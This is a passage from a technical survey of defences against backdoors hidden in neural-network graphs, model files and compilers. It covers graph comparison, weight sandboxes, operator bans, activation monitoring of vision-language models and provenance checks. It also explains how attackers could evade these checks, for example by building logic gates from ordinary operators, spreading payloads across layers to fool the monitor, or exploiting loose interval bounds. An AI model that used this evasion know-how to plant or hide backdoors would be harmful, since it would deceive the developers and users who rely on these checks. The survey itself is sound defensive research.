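A comparison tool matches the operators in a downloaded graph with those in a trusted one and reports any without a match. For the cat-and-dog network with h + T(x) · s added, it would report the trigger detector, one multiplication and one addition. The tool also has to compare connections and fixed numbers, because an attacker can change what a graph computes by making an existing operator read a different value.

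Exporters and compilers rearrange operators, but a developer can avoid most of the resulting differences by exporting the trusted definition with the provider's exporter version and settings. But if that exporter is malicious, both graphs will contain the same extra operators, and comparing them will not reveal the backdoor.

Without the original model for comparison, edited weights are harder to find than an edited graph. An altered weight looks like any of the millions of others, but each operator in a graph has a known function, so a reviewer can sometimes recognise a trigger detector. Reviewers often miss such detectors, though, so reliable detection still requires the original graph.

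A developer can go further than comparison and rebuild the model, loading only the weights from the downloaded file into a trusted definition that doesn't contain the attacker's operators. Rebuilding can also expose an attack like the one by Briglia and colleagues, which saves the trigger's token number and the steering vector alongside the weights. By default, PyTorch's standard loading function stops with an error if a file contains arrays that the definition lacks.

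Rebuilding doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights, and it isn't possible for a model that exists only as a finished file. Rebuilding may also slightly reduce the accuracy of a network trained with an imperfect detector, such as the original checkerboard design, because the weights have adapted to the detector's small outputs. Neither Langford and colleagues nor Briglia and colleagues measured how well automatic graph comparison works, so its error rates on real exports are unclear.

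### Tracing the data that an attacker can read

Langford and colleagues suggest checking only the parts of a network that handle data whose meaning the attacker knows in advance, because a backdoor's trigger detector has to read such data.

The table applies this to the cat-and-dog network with a backdoor. The trigger is the input (9, 9), and the developer will retrain W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ from scratch.

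| Step | Operator | Reads | Does the attacker know what the result means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matrix multiplication | x and W₁ | No |
| 2 | Addition | Step 1 and b₁ | No |
| 3 | ReLU | Step 2 | No |
| 4 | Equality test | x and the constants (9, 9) | Yes |
| 5 | Minimum | Step 4 | Yes |
| 6 | Multiplication | Step 5 and s | Yes |
| 7 | Addition | Steps 3 and 6 | Only the part from step 6 |
| 8 | Matrix multiplication | Step 7 and W₂ | No |
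| 9 | Addition | Step 8 and b₂ | Yes, these are the class scores |

Two operators take x as input. Step 1 belongs to the first trainable layer, where the input should go. Step 4 has no trainable weights, so the reviewer follows its result through steps 5 and 6 to step 7, where it joins the main network. No operator uses the class scores after step 9, so the output is clean. The reviewer has to examine only four unexpected operators, and this method would save far more work on a graph with thousands of operators.

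A program could do much of this tracing, because an ONNX graph lists the values each operator reads. Tracing should also work on the refusal attack by Briglia and colleagues, which passes the prompt's token numbers to layer 14 of LLaVA or layer 24 of Qwen3-VL. A language model normally uses these numbers at the start, to look up each token's internal values, so a connection from them to a middle layer would stand out. The researchers don't report trying this.

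Tracing is much less useful if the developer keeps the supplied weights. Before releasing the model, the attacker can then study every internal value and put a detector anywhere. For example, the altered YOLO model reads its trained output for "cup", and the data-stealing attack reads values that the first layer computes with its trained weights.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues propose the simpler rule of rejecting any architecture with a connection from input to output. Taken literally, this would reject every network, so they presumably mean a connection that bypasses the trained layers. Like a scanner that looks only for parallel paths, the rule could reject networks without backdoors and would miss backdoors that read only the output.

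### Putting trainable layers around the model

Langford and colleagues also propose a "weight sandbox", which adds one small trainable layer before the model and another after it. The first changes the input before it reaches the detector, and the second can change the meaning of the output.

In their example, the first layer is a convolution that looks at one pixel at a time and mixes its colour values. With three colour channels in and out, it has 12 parameters. The second layer mixes the class scores and has 110 parameters for ten classes. The two layers therefore add very little computation, but the developer has to train both.

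The checkerboard detector shows why this can work. With pixel values of −1 and 1, the checkerboard gave a result of about 12,400. If the first layer learns to halve every value, the same image gives about 0.00004, and the backdoor does not activate. The backdoor is still in the network, but the attacker no longer knows which image will trigger it.

Langford and colleagues say they tested the sandbox on their backdoors but give no figures. They write in one place that the sandbox disrupts the backdoors and preserves accuracy, but elsewhere they report a small loss of performance and a backdoor that is only partly disabled.

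They also report no test against an attacker who expects the sandbox. That attacker could use a detector that compares pixels with each other instead of with fixed numbers. A layer that handles each pixel separately gives pixels of the same colour the same new value, so a pattern of repeated values like the one in ImpNet would survive. A layer that blends neighbouring pixels would be harder to evade.

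The layer after the model offers less protection. If the payload multiplies every score by zero, this layer receives only zeros and gives the same answer to every triggered image. If the payload forces class 0 to win, retraining from scratch may give that position a different meaning. The attacker then no longer controls which answer appears, but it may still be wrong.

Two kinds of attack avoid the sandbox. One detects its trigger in the text's token IDs, which a trainable layer can't adjust before the model looks them up. The other uses a malicious compiler, which can put its detector ahead of the sandbox if the developer compiles the sandbox and the model together.

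### Banning operators

A model-sharing platform could ban the operators that attackers use to build logic gates, but attackers would have many alternatives. Langford and colleagues found 1,067 exact NAND gates with four operations, and the number grows exponentially as the search allows more operations. In their published examples, the operation count leaves out addition, subtraction, multiplication, minimum and maximum.

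Banning only unusual functions wouldn't help either. The formula

1 − ReLU(a + b − 1)

is 0 if a and b are both 1, and 1 for the other three combinations of 0 and 1. It is therefore a NAND gate made from ReLU, addition and subtraction, which no platform could ban without rejecting most neural networks.

Langford and colleagues instead suggest banning runs of several operators without learned weights, with exceptions for known functions such as Mish. This would catch the module by Briglia and colleagues, which performs eight such operations. But layer normalisation, a standard part of language models, also uses about seven in a row to subtract an average and divide by the typical spread. The list of exceptions would need to be long, and an attacker could try to make a detector resemble something on it.

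A detector can also consist of ordinary convolutions with frozen weights, which the ban would cover only if it counted frozen weights as fixed numbers. Langford and colleagues would also ban hypernetworks (networks that produce the weights of other networks) because these can change a model's behaviour while it runs. They didn't measure how many backdoored or clean models either ban would reject.

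### Watching the model's internal values

Briglia and colleagues describe their defence in the abstract as an audit of a model's executable logic. But the defence they tested monitors the model's internal values while it runs, without inspecting the code or graph.

The monitor measures how much the internal values change direction from one layer to the next, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If a layer changes (1, 2) to (1, 2.2), the similarity is 0.999. If a payload then adds (4, 0), the result is (5, 2.2) and its similarity to (1, 2) drops to 0.77.

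The researchers trained an isolation forest on clean inputs only, to learn what is normal. An isolation forest splits the data at random points and counts the splits needed to separate each example from the rest. Unusual examples need fewer splits. The researchers set the alarm threshold with a second group of clean inputs and measured false alarms on held-out inputs.

| | BLIP, search results | Qwen3-VL, refusals |
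|---|---|---|
| Measurements per input | 12 | 108 |
| Triggered inputs detected | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 500 of 500 (100%) |
| False alarms on clean inputs | 9.93% | 2.6% |
| Trigger ranked as the main cause | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Alarm stops without the trigger | 87.8% | 98.2% |

The last two rows describe an extra step in which the monitor looks for the word that contributed most to an alarm. It usually finds the trigger, which a developer can then use to reproduce the attack and start looking for the code behind it.

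The false-alarm rates are high for a busy service. With a million clean prompts a day, the Qwen3-VL monitor would raise about 26,000 false alarms, and the BLIP monitor about 99,000. Briglia and colleagues point out that an alarm doesn't prove there is a backdoor.

The test may not fully separate the payload's effect from the trigger's. The BLIP trigger was a Cyrillic letter inside an English word, which is unusual enough that it might affect even a clean model's internal values. The Qwen3-VL controls didn't contain the trigger. Running the triggered prompts through an unmodified model would show how many alarms come from the trigger alone.

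Briglia and colleagues calibrated the monitor for payloads that act at a single layer. They acknowledge that an attacker could spread smaller changes over several layers or design a payload that keeps neighbouring layers similar. A payload that changes only the final scores would not change the measured values. The monitor also can't detect a backdoor until someone uses the trigger.

### Comparing outputs before and after compilation

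A developer can run the same inputs through a model before and after compilation and compare the outputs. This detects ImpNet's backdoor only if the inputs include the trigger.

Comparing outputs on clean images is a poor way to detect DcL-BD, the attack that relies on rounding. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the original and compiled versions of models prepared for the attack disagreed on at most nine of 10,000 clean images. Models without a backdoor disagreed on up to six, so no practical threshold would reliably separate the two groups.

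Neural Cleanse, STRIP, SCAn and MM-BD generally detected BELT, an ordinary weight-level backdoor, but failed to flag DcL-BD models. They examined each DcL-BD model before compilation, while its backdoor was inactive. STRIP needs only a model's outputs, so a developer could also run it after compilation, when the backdoor is active.

Deliberately searching for inputs that give different answers would be more thorough than comparing random images. However, Chen and colleagues found such inputs in 31 of 100 popular models that no attacker had prepared, so finding one isn't good evidence of a backdoor. Fine-tuning greatly weakened DcL-BD but didn't remove this natural effect. In the three fine-tuned models tested, 88 to 126 of 1,000 inputs still led to a trigger that changed the label at least 80% of the time.

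Higher numerical precision may help, because the attack worked less well with 64-bit numbers than with 32-bit or 16-bit ones. But 64-bit arithmetic takes more memory and time, and ONNX Runtime didn't support it in these tests.

### Bounds and proofs

Formal verification tries to prove a statement about every input within a given range, whereas tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. One method that needs little computation is interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value that each operator could produce.

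If both inputs to the clean cat-and-dog network lie between −4 and 4, the first value after the ReLU must lie between 0 and 7 and the second between 0 and 4. These limits change with the weights when the developer retrains the network, but those of a weight-agnostic detector stay the same. For example, the equality test in the backdoored network above always returns a value between 0 and 1.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest looking for components whose output always stays within the same limits, as a sign of a backdoor. They didn't test the idea, and it would flag many harmless components. For example, a sigmoid's output always stays between 0 and 1, and ReLU6's between 0 and 6.

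The calculated limits can also be much wider than the true ones, because the method does not track how values depend on each other. In the checkerboard formula, one factor is largest for an all-white patch and the other for an all-black patch. Interval bounds allow both factors to be at their largest at once, which gives a maximum of about 50,000, although the true maximum is about 12,400.

An attacker could exploit the looseness of interval bounds. One of the detectors by Langford and colleagues creates the constant 0 by subtracting the input from itself. If the input lies between 0 and 1, interval bounds place the result anywhere between −1 and 1. The detector then creates the constant 1 by adding the sigmoid of that 0 to itself, and the bounds place this result between 0.54 and 1.46.

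Interval bounds are practical on large graphs because they need only two numbers for each value, but they tend to become less precise with every layer. Exact methods avoid this by considering whether each ReLU is on or off. There are up to 1,024 combinations for ten ReLUs and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Good solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but large models apply functions like ReLU millions of times.

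Verification also requires a precise statement to prove, and "this model has no backdoor" is too vague. "No sticker of this size changes the answer" is precise enough, but classifiers without a backdoor may also fail it, since a sticker can cover the object. Narrower statements are easier to verify, such as the Batch Isolation Checker's guarantee against leaks between users.

The natural property to verify in a compiler is that the graph computes the same thing before and after each change. Chen and colleagues describe a tool that uses a solver to look for logical errors in some standard transformations in MLIR, a framework for building compilers. In principle, an independent check of this kind could catch an ImpNet-style insertion, because the altered graph gives a different answer when the trigger is present. It can't catch DcL-BD, which depends on rounding differences that compilers normally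 produce.

### Provenance

Langford and colleagues argue that the only way to truly trust a model is to know the full history of its data, weights, architecture and tools, but they don't test this. A complete history shows whom the developer is trusting, but any of those people could still be malicious or careless.

Signing is one way to protect part of that history. The publisher signs a short fingerprint of each file, so anyone can check that the files haven't changed since. The check still succeeds if the publisher signed a backdoored file, because it only confirms who issued the file and that it is unchanged.

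The signature also has to cover more than the weights. An attacker can add operators to a well-known model without changing its weights, so a signature on the weights alone would remain valid. Langford and colleagues therefore want checks to cover architectures and their individual components as well as data and weights. For a model that comes with its own code, this means signing the definition, configuration and tokenizer too.

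Checking a signature from a known publisher is safer than relying on a model's name. Langford and colleagues describe "AIJacking", in which attackers registered names that other Hugging Face models had previously used. Software that loaded a model by its old name could receive the attacker's version, which wouldn't carry the original publisher's signature. But a valid signature is little help if the attacker has taken over the publisher's systems. Briglia and colleagues cite a 2026 incident involving LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, as evidence that attackers compromise trusted AI software.

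Reproducible builds address tampering during export or compilation. Two parties start from the same definition and weights, run the same tools separately, and check that the finished files are identical. A difference could mean that one party's computer added something. If both use the same malicious compiler, both files will contain the same backdoor. The DcL-BD attack would also pass this check, since it uses the official compiler. Builds that nobody has tampered with may also differ, because some compilers choose between versions of an operator by timing them on the machine.

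A component inventory lists the software and files that went into a product. It helps a company find affected products after someone discovers a backdoor, but it can't detect the backdoor itself. For example, if someone found a backdoor in the source file that defines CLIP encoders for three image generators, an inventory that recorded the file's exact version would show which services needed replacing. Langford and colleagues note that tracking components is hard in modern software, where packages depend on many others, which have dependencies of their own.

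### Defences by point of entry

In this table, "argued" means that a defence should help but the studies discussed here report no measurements of its effect. The architecture-search column covers EVAS-style networks, which have no built-in detector.

| Defence | Architecture definition | Model file | Compiler | Architecture search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph comparison | Argued | Argued | Argued for ImpNet, using the compiler's intermediate graph | Usually no reference graph |
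| Rebuilding from trusted sources | Argued | Argued | Argued for ImpNet, with a trusted compiler | Requires a different architecture |
| Tracing input and output | Argued | Argued, but weaker with the supplied weights | Argued for ImpNet, using the intermediate graph | No detector to find |
| Weight sandbox | Tested, no figures given | Argued, if the developer can train the added layers | No help if compiled with the model | Not tested |
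| Operator bans | Argued | Argued | Argued for ImpNet, using the intermediate graph | No help |
| Monitoring internal values | Tested, 92.4% and 100% detected | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Comparing outputs around compilation | No help | No help | Tested on DcL-BD, failed on clean images | No help |
| Fine-tuning | Tested, failed | Expected to fail | Tested on DcL-BD, weakened it | Tested on EVAS, weakened it slightly |
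| Interval bounds | Argued | Argued | Not tested | Not tested |
| Signing | Argued, if it covers the code | Argued | Argued, if it covers the compiler | No help if the publisher signs the vulnerable design |
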